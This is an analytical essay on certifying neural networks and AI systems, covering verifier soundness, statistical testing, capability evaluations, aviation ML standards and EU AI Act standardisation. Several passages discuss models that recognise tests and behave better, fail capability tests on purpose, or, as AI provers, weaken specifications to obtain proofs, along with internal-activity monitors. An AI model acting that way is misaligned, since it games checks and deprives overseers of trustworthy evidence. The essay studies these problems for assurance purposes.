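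Language models are much harder to verify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to certify that the next token (roughly, the next word) predicted by GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, stays the same when the numbers representing the input change by up to 0.002. The attempt succeeded for 40% of 50 samples. A smaller safety factor raised the share to 54%, but some of those results were unsound. Raising the factor to 2 removed every unsound case found in 450 checks. This is useful evidence, but it comes from testing the method, and an authority applying DO-333 would want an argument that the factor is always large enough.

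Even a perfect result of this kind would be no evidence about a different prompt. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that no method that treats the model as a black box can feasibly verify a claim about all prompts, because in the worst case it has to try every one. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts. A verifier that analyzes the model's internals can cover many inputs at once, but someone must first describe the set of inputs mathematically.

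Proof is therefore most promising for small, fixed networks whose inputs have a physical meaning. One of the competition's oldest problem sets concerns networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. These networks have only five inputs, so an engineer can state a property that covers a whole range of flight situations, rather than only small changes to a single image.

### When the verifier is wrong

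Verifiers contain bugs too, and these are hard to find. If one tool reports a proof and no other tool can find a counterexample, nobody knows whether the proof is correct. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) addressed this by training 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while classifying nearly everything nearby correctly. Of these deliberate errors, they kept the 206 that strong automated attacks had failed to find. A verifier that reported robustness around one of them had to be wrong.

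Three of the four verifiers tested "proved" properties that were false. On one network with nine planted errors, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" all nine false properties in one of their modes. Both tools relied on the same software library, which handled a type of averaging layer incorrectly. The library's developers fixed the bug once they had the test cases. Without the planted errors, the agreement between two leading tools would have looked like strong evidence. A committee that accepts a comparison of two tools in place of qualification should therefore ask which components the tools share.

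Competition results can't replace a justification of soundness either. In VNN-COMP, a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one costs 150 and "unknown" earns nothing. On average, a tool gains points by answering whenever it is more than 94% likely to be right. SobolBox, which tests sample inputs and searches for the worst outputs, reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". Yet the organisers counted only two incorrect results for SobolBox in 2026, against 94 for NeuralSAT, whose method is meant to be sound. (The count includes missing counterexamples, so the 94 were not necessarily false proofs.)

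A sound proof can also fail to apply to the network as deployed. Verifiers normally analyse a network as if it calculated with exact numbers, but computers round, so the order of operations can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, because the computer can't store 2^53 + 1 exactly, whereas 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that use such differences to misbehave only on particular hardware or software. Every verifier they tested missed the misbehaviour.

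This resembles aviation's problem of showing that a proof about source code still holds for the compiled program. It also arises without an attacker: in the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. One response is to analyse the program itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers for testing tools that do this. A standard that gives credit for a network proof should at least require the applicant to name the hardware, number format and software version, and to show that the proof accounts for the rounding they introduce.

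### What a run of tests without a failure shows

Some verification tools already combine proof with statistics. NNV can handle larger networks by using a method called conformal prediction, but its developers note that this provides only probabilistic guarantees. A committee should credit such a result as a statistical claim, even if it comes from a verification tool.

The basic statistical claim is simple to derive. If a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough tests that a system this bad would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

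(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1%, this gives 298.1, so the tester needs 299 tests without a failure. For p = 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives a handy approximation.

The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is. It is not the probability that this particular system fails less than 1% of the time, which also depends on what people knew about the system beforehand.

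If one test fails, the tester can't discard the result. With one failure in 299 tests, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%, and getting back to 1% takes a total of 473 tests. If the developer repairs the system, the repaired version is a new system and needs new tests. If a company tests 20 versions that each fail 1% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them passes all 299 tests by luck. A standard should therefore require applicants to report every attempt.

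The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent draws from the conditions of use. Suppose a tester writes 23 questions and words each one 13 ways, which makes 299 tests. If the model handles all the versions of a question alike, the tester has in effect run only 23 tests, and a clean result rules out only failure rates above 12%. Tests in English also provide no bound on the failure rate for users who write in Turkish.

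The bound also doesn't apply to attackers, who don't choose their inputs at random. Someone who finds one prompt that works can reuse it many times. Even a low failure rate may be too high. A chatbot that fails in 0.1% of a million daily conversations fails a thousand times a day, and the aircraft software that Rushby considered is the extreme case. Statistical testing works best when the tolerable failure rate is high enough to measure in practice.

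### Capability tests and elicitation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. In red teaming, people or programs try to make a model misbehave. A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network.

All of these techniques give one-sided evidence. A model that breaks into a realistic test network has that capability, even if it fails in later tests. If it doesn't break in, it may be unable to, or the evaluator may have used a poor prompt, too few attempts or the wrong tools. Red teaming has the same limit. A successful attack proves a weakness, but a week without one may only mean that the team was unlucky or not skilled enough.

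The number of attempts alone can change an evaluation's result. A model that solves a task 10% of the time will usually fail if the evaluator tries once, but it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A criminal who can see whether an attack worked will try again after a failure.

A low score is therefore only as reliable as the evidence of elicitation, the evaluator's effort to draw out a model's best performance. An international network of government institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), completed its first guidance for outside evaluators in 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance covers how to improve elicitation step by step and how to keep model settings and scoring comparable between evaluations.

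Guidance on procedure is useful, but a committee would also want evidence that the procedure works. It could borrow the idea behind SoundnessBench and give evaluators a model that has a known skill but normally hides it. If an evaluator can't find the planted skill, the committee should give little weight to that evaluator's failure to find a dangerous one.

Secrecy makes the evidence harder to check. In an article that AISI summarises, Canada's AI safety institute argues for being as open as possible about methods while withholding sensitive material, such as test questions about biological weapons. This is reasonable, but a standard would then need some way for authorities to inspect the withheld material.

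### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. This matters most in alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, often by giving it an opportunity to misbehave.

Such suspicion would undermine the assumption that the tests come from the conditions of use. Suppose an evaluator runs 299 tests without a failure, but the model's output mentions a suspicion of being tested in 96% of them. If suspicion affects the model's behaviour, only the remaining 12 or so tests resemble ordinary use, and they rule out only failure rates above 22%. Running more tests of the same kind would be inefficient, since 24 out of every 25 would add nothing. Even the 12 are doubtful, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

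Even this much suspicion wouldn't prove that the model behaved better because of it. The model might reasonably wonder whether a scenario is artificial and then do what it would have done anyway. But the developer is asking for credit, so it should have to provide evidence on whether the suspicion made a difference. It could compare the model's behaviour in otherwise identical tests with stronger and weaker signs that they are artificial, or replay real tasks from ordinary use.

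Misbehaviour is still alarming when a model suspects it is being tested, but good behaviour is less reassuring. In a capability test, a model that wanted to appear harmless could fail on purpose, which is another reason to distrust low scores. The topics AISI lists for the international guidance don't include evaluation awareness, but a standard that uses test results as evidence of good behaviour will have to address it.

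### Mistakes by automated graders

The statistical bound also assumes that somebody notices every failure. Evaluators often leave this to an automated grader, which can make mistakes. If the grader misses 20% of failures at random, the evaluator needs 373 clean tests instead of 299 to support a 1% limit on the failure rate. If it always misses one type of failure, such as harmful advice written as poetry, running more tests will not reveal those failures.

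False alarms distort the results in the other direction, by inflating the number of reported failures. Suppose 10,000 conversations contain 10 real failures. A grader that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations will report about 108 failures, of which 8 are real. That raw count is more than ten times the true number.

People can correct for this by checking everything the grader flags and a random sample of what it passes. However, measuring how often it misses a rare failure requires many known examples. If the grader catches all 10 of 10 known failures, it could still be missing up to 26% of such failures, by the same formula as before. According to AISI, Singapore's institute recommends combining fixed rules, language models and human judgement. This should help if the methods don't all miss the same cases.

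### Interpretability as evidence

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. This could in principle address some of the problems above, since intentions concealed by a model's answers might still be detectable in that activity.

The explanations can be unreliable, however. Researchers often read them from a simpler network trained to imitate part of the model. This network's active elements, called features, have labels that people can understand. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how stable these features are when the wording changes, using five families of small language models. In one example, the features for a sentence about culturing a pathogen changed to features about workplace culture after a synonym replacement. Someone who relied on the new features would have let a dangerous request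 through.

In the least stable case, replacing a single word left about 8 of the 20 most active features in place in the worst-affected layer, and rephrasing the whole sentence left about 2. In the most stable case, the numbers were about 16 and 11. The small replacements also changed GPT-2's own next-word prediction 21% of the time, so the instability was not always a fault in the explanations.

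Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to calculate a limit on how far the imitation can differ from the model. Retraining reduced that limit by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2, but they could still guarantee only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features. They also had to analyse each layer separately, because verifiers can't yet handle a whole language model. This method is a promising way to turn an explanation into a checkable claim, but it is far from ready for certification.

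For now, a committee could give credit to a monitor, a program that looks for signs of misbehaviour in a model's internal activity, without accepting any explanation of why it works. The developer would measure what share of known cases of misbehaviour the monitor catches, including reworded ones, and claim only that detection rate. A monitor that hasn't been tested this way can still be useful for finding problems, but a lack of alerts from it shouldn't replace another safeguard.

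### When AI writes the proofs

In aviation, labour made up a large part of the cost of proof, as Dassault's trial on hand-written code showed. AI is now taking over much of this work. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, 2025) tested language models on writing code together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. The models succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, a programming language designed for proof, and 27% in Lean, a more general proof system. In the year before the study, language models' success rate on pure verification in Dafny rose from 68% to 96%.

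An authority doesn't need to trust the AI that wrote a proof if it trusts the program that checks the proof. This makes checkable proofs more attractive than they were when the committee wrote DO-333. Some companies that couldn't afford proof specialists may now be able to use formal methods.

AI can write verifiers as well. Two people built Vibecheck, which came second in VNN-COMP 2026, in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code. It settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. An authority might still hesitate to qualify a large tool whose developers may not have read all of its code. If the tool produced a proof that a separate program could check, the authority could avoid having to qualify the tool itself. Ladner and colleagues call such proofs a longer-term goal for the competition. A standards committee could require them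 for credit sooner, at least from tools without other evidence of soundness.

Deciding what to prove is no easier when AI makes proofs easy to produce. When Airbus developers wrote the contract after the code, the contract could repeat the code's mistakes. An AI system that writes the specification, the code and the proof could make the same error thousands of times, and if its only goal is a successful proof, a weak specification is the easiest way to get one. The committee should require an independent person to approve the specification before the search for a proof begins, and to approve it again whenever it changes. Reviewers' time will then probably limit how many proofs an applicant can use, since a person has to read each specification.

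Some requirements may be hard to formalise however good the prover is. One VNN-COMP problem set concerns a small network that should recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Its designers generated many variations of each question, had another network convert them into lists of numbers, and drew a box around the results. A verifier can prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. But a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the network that does the conversion. An applicant would still need evidence, probably from testing, that the box contains the questions people really ask.

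## How aviation is drafting rules for machine learning

Aviation regulators and standards bodies are drafting rules for machine learning (ML), in which a developer trains a program on examples instead of writing out what it should do. EUROCAE and the American standards organisation SAE International set up a joint committee for this in 2019. The committee's standard was still a draft in early December 2026. EASA has published guidance on the evidence it expects to accept, and the FAA has agreed with a manufacturer on how to approve one small neural network.

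### Why DO-178C does not fit

DO-178C calls for engineers to trace code to requirements. If a conventional program recommends a cruising altitude that saves fuel, a reviewer can find the lines that compare fuel use at different altitudes. A neural network's learned weights together produce every recommendation, and no single weight can be traced to a particular requirement. If the training data has no headwinds above 100 knots, the network will still recommend an altitude in a stronger headwind, even though nobody decided what that altitude should be.

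The network's code could still pass most of DO-178C's checks. An engineer could write a requirement to multiply the inputs by a list of weights and add up the results, and a programmer could implement it with perfect traceability. But this wouldn't show whether the weights produce good advice. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) likewise says that existing practice before and after training stays mostly unchanged but doesn't cover the step from data to trained model.

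The committee began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which EUROCAE calls ER-022 and SAE calls AIR6988. The analysis reviewed existing standards for software, hardware and systems, and outlined what a new standard would need. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, summarises the concerns it raised. Gaps in the training data can cause unintended behaviour, which conventional checks are bad at detecting. Designers and users may be unable to explain what a model does. Engineers also have to combine the model's statistical performance with safety assessments of conventional equipment.

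By publishing this list first, the committee gave outsiders something to compare the later draft with.

### What the committee is drafting

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the seventh draft of a new standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The standard covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic management. Its first issue is limited to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and the model must stop learning before it enters service. Developers can't use the standard for Level A or B functions, whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The standard also excludes information security and human factors.

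The draft introduces the "ML constituent", which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need. For a network that finds runways in camera images, the constituent would include the program that resizes the images, because resizing can blur them and a network trained on sharp images might fail on blurred ones.

The constituent forms a new layer between the standards for whole systems and those for software and hardware, which stay as they are. A supplement to DO-178C would probably have been too narrow, since a constituent can include hardware as well as software. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, the developer works through these steps:

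1. Engineers define what the constituent must do and the conditions it must work in, called its operational design domain.
2. They collect data, check its quality, and divide it into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They design and train the model.
4. They verify the trained model against its requirements.
5. Programmers or hardware engineers implement the model under the existing standards, and the developer shows that it still performs as it did after training.

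Formal proof would be most useful in step 4. Cofer divides the search for unintended behaviour into three parts. Generalisation concerns inputs between the training examples, such as a headwind of 47 knots when the data contains only 45 and 50. Stability concerns small changes to a known example, and robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the operational design domain.

Step 5 raises a difficulty similar to that of property preservation in DO-333. Engineers often train a model on powerful computers and then convert it for a small processor on the aircraft. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, checking the software and hardware items separately is not enough to verify the converted model, so the developer must assess it after integration.

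The number of objectives and the evidence required depend on how serious a failure would be. The committee calls its approach performance-based and equates safety in ML with meeting performance thresholds. A threshold for average accuracy alone would be too weak, because a network that is right 99.9% of the time could still be wrong every time at one small airport. The requirements for representative data and for finding unintended behaviour therefore matter a great deal.

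Excluding Levels A and B is cautious, but the exclusion applies however simple the network is. In 2023, Cofer proposed allowing simple networks at any level if the developer could justify the absence of unintended behaviour, for example by formal proof. A simple network was one that took a few numerical sensor inputs with known limits, which excludes images. The committee's limit is easier to apply because every aircraft function already has a level, but it gives companies little incentive to choose a network small enough for formal proof.

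### The slipping publication date

SAE's first ballot on the draft ended on 7 April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the draft to public comment from 1 August to mid-September. The committee then planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's page, still lists the standard as a draft and gives a later target. The committee next meets on 7 December 2026.

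| Document | Target in August 2025 | Target in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARP6983/ED-324 | June 2026 | 31 December 2026 |
| Worked use cases | Second quarter of 2026 | 30 June 2027 |
| Extension to reinforcement learning | A second issue, no date | Gap analysis by 30 June 2027 |

If the committee meets its new target, it will have taken about seven years, roughly as long as the committee that wrote DO-178C and its supplements. The delay to the use cases may do more harm than the delay to the standard. DO-333 had the same problem, since NASA's worked examples came out more than two years after it. The ML committee originally planned to publish the use cases at about the same time as the standard, which would have been better.

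### EASA's "anticipated" means of compliance

Without waiting for the committee, EASA published a concept paper on ML in December 2021 and a second issue in March 2024. The second issue covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them in a team (Level 2). A proposed third issue, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation" (Level 3), in which the human user may not be present.

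The concept paper sets objectives for what EASA calls learning assurance, which is evidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. Where possible, it also lists "anticipated" means of compliance. In the second issue, EASA says it will complete these using research, discussions on certification projects, and industry standards such as the committee's.

Applicants can see from the label what EASA is likely to accept, but they get no credit in advance. EASA warns that the guidelines are not in themselves "any warranty of fitness to obtain a final EASA approval", though it may refer to them in a certification review item for a particular project. The applicant still has to persuade EASA, but starts with a published list of objectives, which companies that proposed formal proof under DO-178B did not have.

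A provisional label also lets EASA change its mind after a bad trial without taking away something companies already rely on. But "anticipated" can cover very different degrees of readiness. A careful company can document the origin of its training data today, but another of EASA's objectives, calculating a limit on how badly a model will perform on new inputs, is much harder to meet. The label alone doesn't show how close a method is to acceptance, so EASA should state what evidence each method still lacks.

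EASA has gathered some of the evidence through joint projects. It began developing learning assurance with the company Daedalean in 2020 and studied automatic taxiing with Boeing. In May 2022 it launched MLEAP, a research project in which Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis studied data, generalisation and robustness. According to EASA, the project's test cases were speech recognition for air traffic control, drone collision avoidance, and image-based maintenance inspection.

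EASA is also turning the guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, that responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and 2 systems. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses as of September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

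EASA wanted the ARP6983/ED-324 standard in time to support its rulemaking, but the comment period on its proposed rules closed nine months before the standard's current target date. If the rules take effect first, companies will know what they must achieve but will have no agreed method for showing that they have achieved it.

### ForMuLA: proofs about a bearing-life estimator

The most relevant of EASA's joint projects is ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), which it completed with Collins Aerospace in April 2023. ForMuLA studied a deep neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so a mistake doesn't directly affect an aircraft in flight.

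Collins wanted to prove that the estimates were stable, robust and monotonic. Monotonicity could mean that signs of greater wear never increase the estimated life. The project also used statistical methods to check the quality of the data.

A stability property limits how far the estimate can move when the inputs change slightly. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, gives a general way to write such properties. Let X be a set of sensor readings and Z any other set within 5% of it. If f(Z) is the network's estimate, and l and u are the lowest and highest acceptable values, define

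g(Z) = max(f(Z) − u, l − f(Z))

The property holds if g is never above 0. Suppose the limits are 190 and 210 hours. If a verifier proves that every estimate near X lies between 193 and 208 hours, g is at most −2, so the property holds. If some Z leads to an estimate of 213 hours, g is 3 there, and the developer has found a violation.

The verifier might also calculate a range of 188 to 209 hours, which is inconclusive because a sound method can overestimate the range. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini et al., 2023) therefore combines abstract interpretation, which can prove a property, with simulations that search for violations. If neither succeeds, the question remains open.

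Kirov and colleagues' numerical results confirmed that the approach could be applied to the estimator. But the requirements cover all possible sensor readings, and verifying them directly was too difficult, so the researchers verified local versions around the points in the test dataset. They left it to future work to show how well these local versions approximate the original requirements.

Proofs of stability around individual test points can leave most of the input space uncovered. Suppose a network has five inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the test points form a grid with a spacing of 0.1. If the developer proves stability within 0.02 of each point, the proofs cover about 40% of each input's range but only 0.4^5, or about 1%, of all input combinations, even with 161,051 test points. Successful local proofs are useful evidence about small disturbances, but they don't rule out strange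 behaviour elsewhere.

EASA concluded that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of its key objectives, but that the tools needed further development, especially for models with many inputs. The report recommended no particular method or tool. In announcing the report, EASA described some formal approaches as "efficient means of compliance", but the report's more cautious assessment seems closer to the evidence. Collins also had a commercial interest in the result, since one of the project's stated goals was to position the company as a technology leader.

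Networks from the estimator are now one of the problem sets in VNN-COMP, which gives tool developers a realistic industrial case to practise on.

A separate analysis, which used the verifier Marabou on a Boeing collision-avoidance network, was more informative about safety. Cofer reports that the network always turned away, as intended, from an aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Finding such a case before flight may be more useful to a developer than many successful proofs.

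### The FAA's approach

The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications before it writes general rules. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety favours starting with narrow, less critical functions and with models that stop learning before they enter service. The agency handles new methods through issue papers.

Collins used this process for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It chose a Level D function, whose failure has only minor effects, and the pilot makes the decision. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, its training data and process, and test results. Collins and the FAA agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that companies can get ML certified under existing processes, but one simple advisory function is weak evidence for this. The network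 also replaced a slower conventional algorithm, which presumably gave Collins reliable answers to compare it with, but a network that recognises runways has no such reference.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that ARP6983/ED-324 emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model, and wants evidence of properties such as the model's expected error and its sensitivity to small input changes. This concern is reasonable for Level D functions, where occasional errors are tolerable and developers can measure how often they occur. Evidence about process becomes more important as the acceptable failure rate falls below what testing can verify.

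The FAA is also funding research on other approaches. In a report for the agency, Paul, Prince and colleagues apply one called "Overarching Properties" to an AI system that helps align an aircraft with the runway. Under this approach, an applicant must support a few broad claims with evidence.

### The terms for formal proof

The committee has not admitted formal proof of neural networks as a means of compliance. Its standard is unpublished, and none of the supporting documents on EUROCAE's list is a counterpart to DO-333 for neural networks. EASA is only slightly further along. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that formal methods for networks are "being explored as acceptable means of compliance".

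An applicant can still propose a proof for a particular project, through a certification review item in Europe or an issue paper in the US. The applicant would have to show that the verifier is sound, justify the choice of properties and account for rounding on the aircraft's computer, without agreed rules on how much evidence is enough. DO-333 at least provides conditions for the first two.

The DO-333 subgroup could also draw on Airbus's unit proofs for the A380, which authorities had already accepted. ForMuLA can't serve as a similar precedent, because it demonstrated what verifiers could do but didn't replace any evidence that an approval depended on. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe Collins's evidence for the altitude network as documentation and test results.

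A network with few inputs would be a good candidate for a first project. Clavière, also of Collins, describes a method that repeatedly divides the whole input space of such a network and uses formal verification to bound the network's error on new inputs. Cutting each of five inputs into 20 parts would give 3.2 million boxes, which would take about nine hours to check at a hundredth of a second per box. If every check succeeded, the proofs would cover the whole operational design domain, including the gaps between test points that ForMuLA left open. The FAA or EASA could then accept the proofs in place of a specified set of tests and publish its reasons.

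## Admitting techniques into harmonised standards under the EU AI Act

In aviation, a company can negotiate with the FAA or EASA over an unproven technique before the work starts. Companies rarely have that opportunity under the EU's AI Act. Its main product rules apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps to run critical infrastructure. The provider, which is the company that puts such a system on the market, usually decides for itself whether its evidence is good enough. The committee that writes the harmonised standards therefore has to settle in advance much of what an aviation authority settles project by project.

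### From request to presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard normally goes through six steps:

1. The Commission requests it. The current request, C(2025) 3871, covers ten areas, among them risk management, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and quality management.
2. Experts draft it in JTC 21, the joint AI committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but don't vote or draft.
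3. National standards bodies hold a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment on the draft.
4. The national bodies take a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
5. The Commission assesses the standard against the Act and the request.
6. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40 of the Act, authorities must then presume that a system following the standard meets the requirements it covers.

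The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that this presumption puts the burden on public authorities to prove that a system does not conform. In aviation, the burden of proof stays with the applicant.

The presumption of conformity applies only to the legal requirements that a standard's clauses cover. Each standard needs an annex, called Annex Z, that matches its clauses to the legal requirements and lists what they leave uncovered. For example, if the robustness clauses deal only with noisy input data, a provider that follows them still has to show by other means that its system copes with a failed sensor.

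The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) requires the standards to include, where applicable, verification and testing methods with objectively checkable criteria. The standards must also reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defines as consolidated findings accepted as good practice. This "does not necessarily imply the latest scientific research still in an experimental stage". JTC 21 may therefore leave an immature technique out, though the definition does not forbid including one.

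The two instructions can conflict. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, points out that the Commission has asked for standards in areas where no state of the art exists. There, JTC 21 can either specify a method that isn't yet good practice or leave a requirement without objective criteria.

The European Commission's assessment of standards favours some techniques over others. In reply to an inquiry by the EU's Ombudsman, the Commission said it will use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Among other things, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product rather than a company's competence or resources.

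A rule like DO-333's, which requires applicants to justify soundness without specifying what would be convincing, might fail the first of these criteria. Red teaming has trouble meeting the other two, because different teams find different weaknesses and the result depends heavily on their skill. JTC 21 could partly address this by specifying the kinds of attack a test must include, the number of attempts and what testers must record. But a team can meet all of those conditions and still be bad at finding weaknesses.

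### Challenging a citation, and the fallback in Article 41

A member state or the European Parliament can formally object that a cited standard doesn't fully satisfy the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it, or withdraw it. Suppose a standard accepts proofs from neural network verifiers, and someone shows that the permitted calculations ignore rounding errors. The Commission could keep the citation but exclude the clause permitting those calculations from the presumption of conformity, much as the FAA accepted ASTM's standard on systems and equipment without its tables.

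But a researcher who discovers such a flaw can't start this procedure and has to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so. This is a slow way to correct mistakes in a field where researchers often find bugs in leading tools. CEN and CENELEC should provide a public channel for reporting errors in any technique they admit, and forward serious reports to the Commission.

Under Article 41, as adopted in 2024, the Commission can also write the technical rules itself, as "common specifications". It can do this only if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline, or deliver standards that depart from the request or don't sufficiently address fundamental rights. The Official Journal must also cite no harmonised standard covering the same requirements, and no such citation can be expected within a reasonable time. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as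 harmonised standards. A provider that doesn't follow them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

CEN and CENELEC have missed the deadline, so for most of the ten areas the remaining question is how long it is reasonable to wait. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it wasn't planning common specifications but would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate. It might issue guidance to fill the gap, but I expect that would help companies less, because guidance carries no presumption of conformity.

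### One standard in force

JTC 21's first standard for the Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, lists the other standards as still under development, including those on risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

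EN 18286 changes little for verification techniques, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that it "changes everything". The standard supports Article 17, which requires providers to have documented procedures for matters such as testing. A provider can have excellent procedures for running a test that reveals almost nothing. No cited standard yet gives a presumption that a system is accurate or robust enough.

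JTC 21 has a lot of freedom in choosing methods for accuracy and robustness. For accuracy, the Commission wants providers to select and declare suitable metrics, measure them reliably and validate the results. It also wants tools and metrics for particular kinds of system where these are justified. For robustness, the Commission's standardisation request only requires JTC 21 to cover everything in Article 15(4) of the Act, which calls for systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The request doesn't mention formal proof, adversarial testing or any other way of verifying resilience.

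Companies outside the committee have trouble planning around its choices. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements. A method required in one draft can also become an example in the next. Until the Commission cites a robustness standard, using the methods in it gives no presumption of conformity, whether the draft requires them or lists them as examples.

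The delays have changed the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It postpones the high-risk rules, which were due to start applying in August 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC's deadline for all ten areas, which they missed |
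| 14 October 2026 | Citation of EN 18286:2026 takes effect |
| 28 February 2027 | The Commission's request expires |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules start for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and law enforcement |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules start for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover |

The request expires in February, so the Commission may have to extend or replace it if drafting continues past then. It has already replaced its 2023 request.

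### The accelerated procedure

CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the standards work in October 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that their technical boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would see each draft for final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next version of the standard.

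The committee's hundreds of experts had already been arguing heatedly over working methods, participation rules and governance, according to Smith in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*. Smith sees a tension between meeting the legal deadline and producing technically sound standards with broad support. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, that they had consulted consumer, union and other stakeholder organisations, and that the enquiry remained open to everyone.

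That reply addresses who can comment, but for an immature technique the larger problem is when the committee has to respond. Suppose a researcher shows during the enquiry that a verifier the draft permits "proves" false properties. If enough national bodies still approve the draft, CEN and CENELEC can publish it unchanged and leave the correction to the next version. The Commission could refuse to cite it, but only if its reviewers recognise that the comment is serious. JTC 21 should therefore keep new techniques out of the binding parts of any standard published through this shortcut, or at least resolve every comment on them before publication.

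iTeh's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* records that a formal approval vote on the quality management standard closed in June 2026, so the standard seems to have taken the longer route.

### When nobody outside checks the evidence

Self-assessment is the main difference from aviation. Under Article 43, providers of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act check their own quality management and technical documentation, then declare that the system conforms. National market surveillance authorities can ask for the evidence later, but unlike aviation authorities, they don't have to approve it before the system goes on sale.

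There are exceptions. AI in a product such as a medical device goes through that product's existing procedure, which may involve a notified body (an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products). The provider of a biometric system, such as one that identifies people by their faces, may do its own assessment only if it fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it has to use a notified body.

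Under this last rule, an independent assessor examines a new technique for biometric systems until a harmonised standard admits it, after which providers can stop using the assessor. Smith describes a similar change for radio equipment, where nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive assessments by independent notified bodies to meet certain cybersecurity obligations until the EU harmonised EN 18031 in 2025. Dropping the assessor saves money and loses little if the technique is mature, but it removes outside review of an immature technique just as many more companies start to use it.

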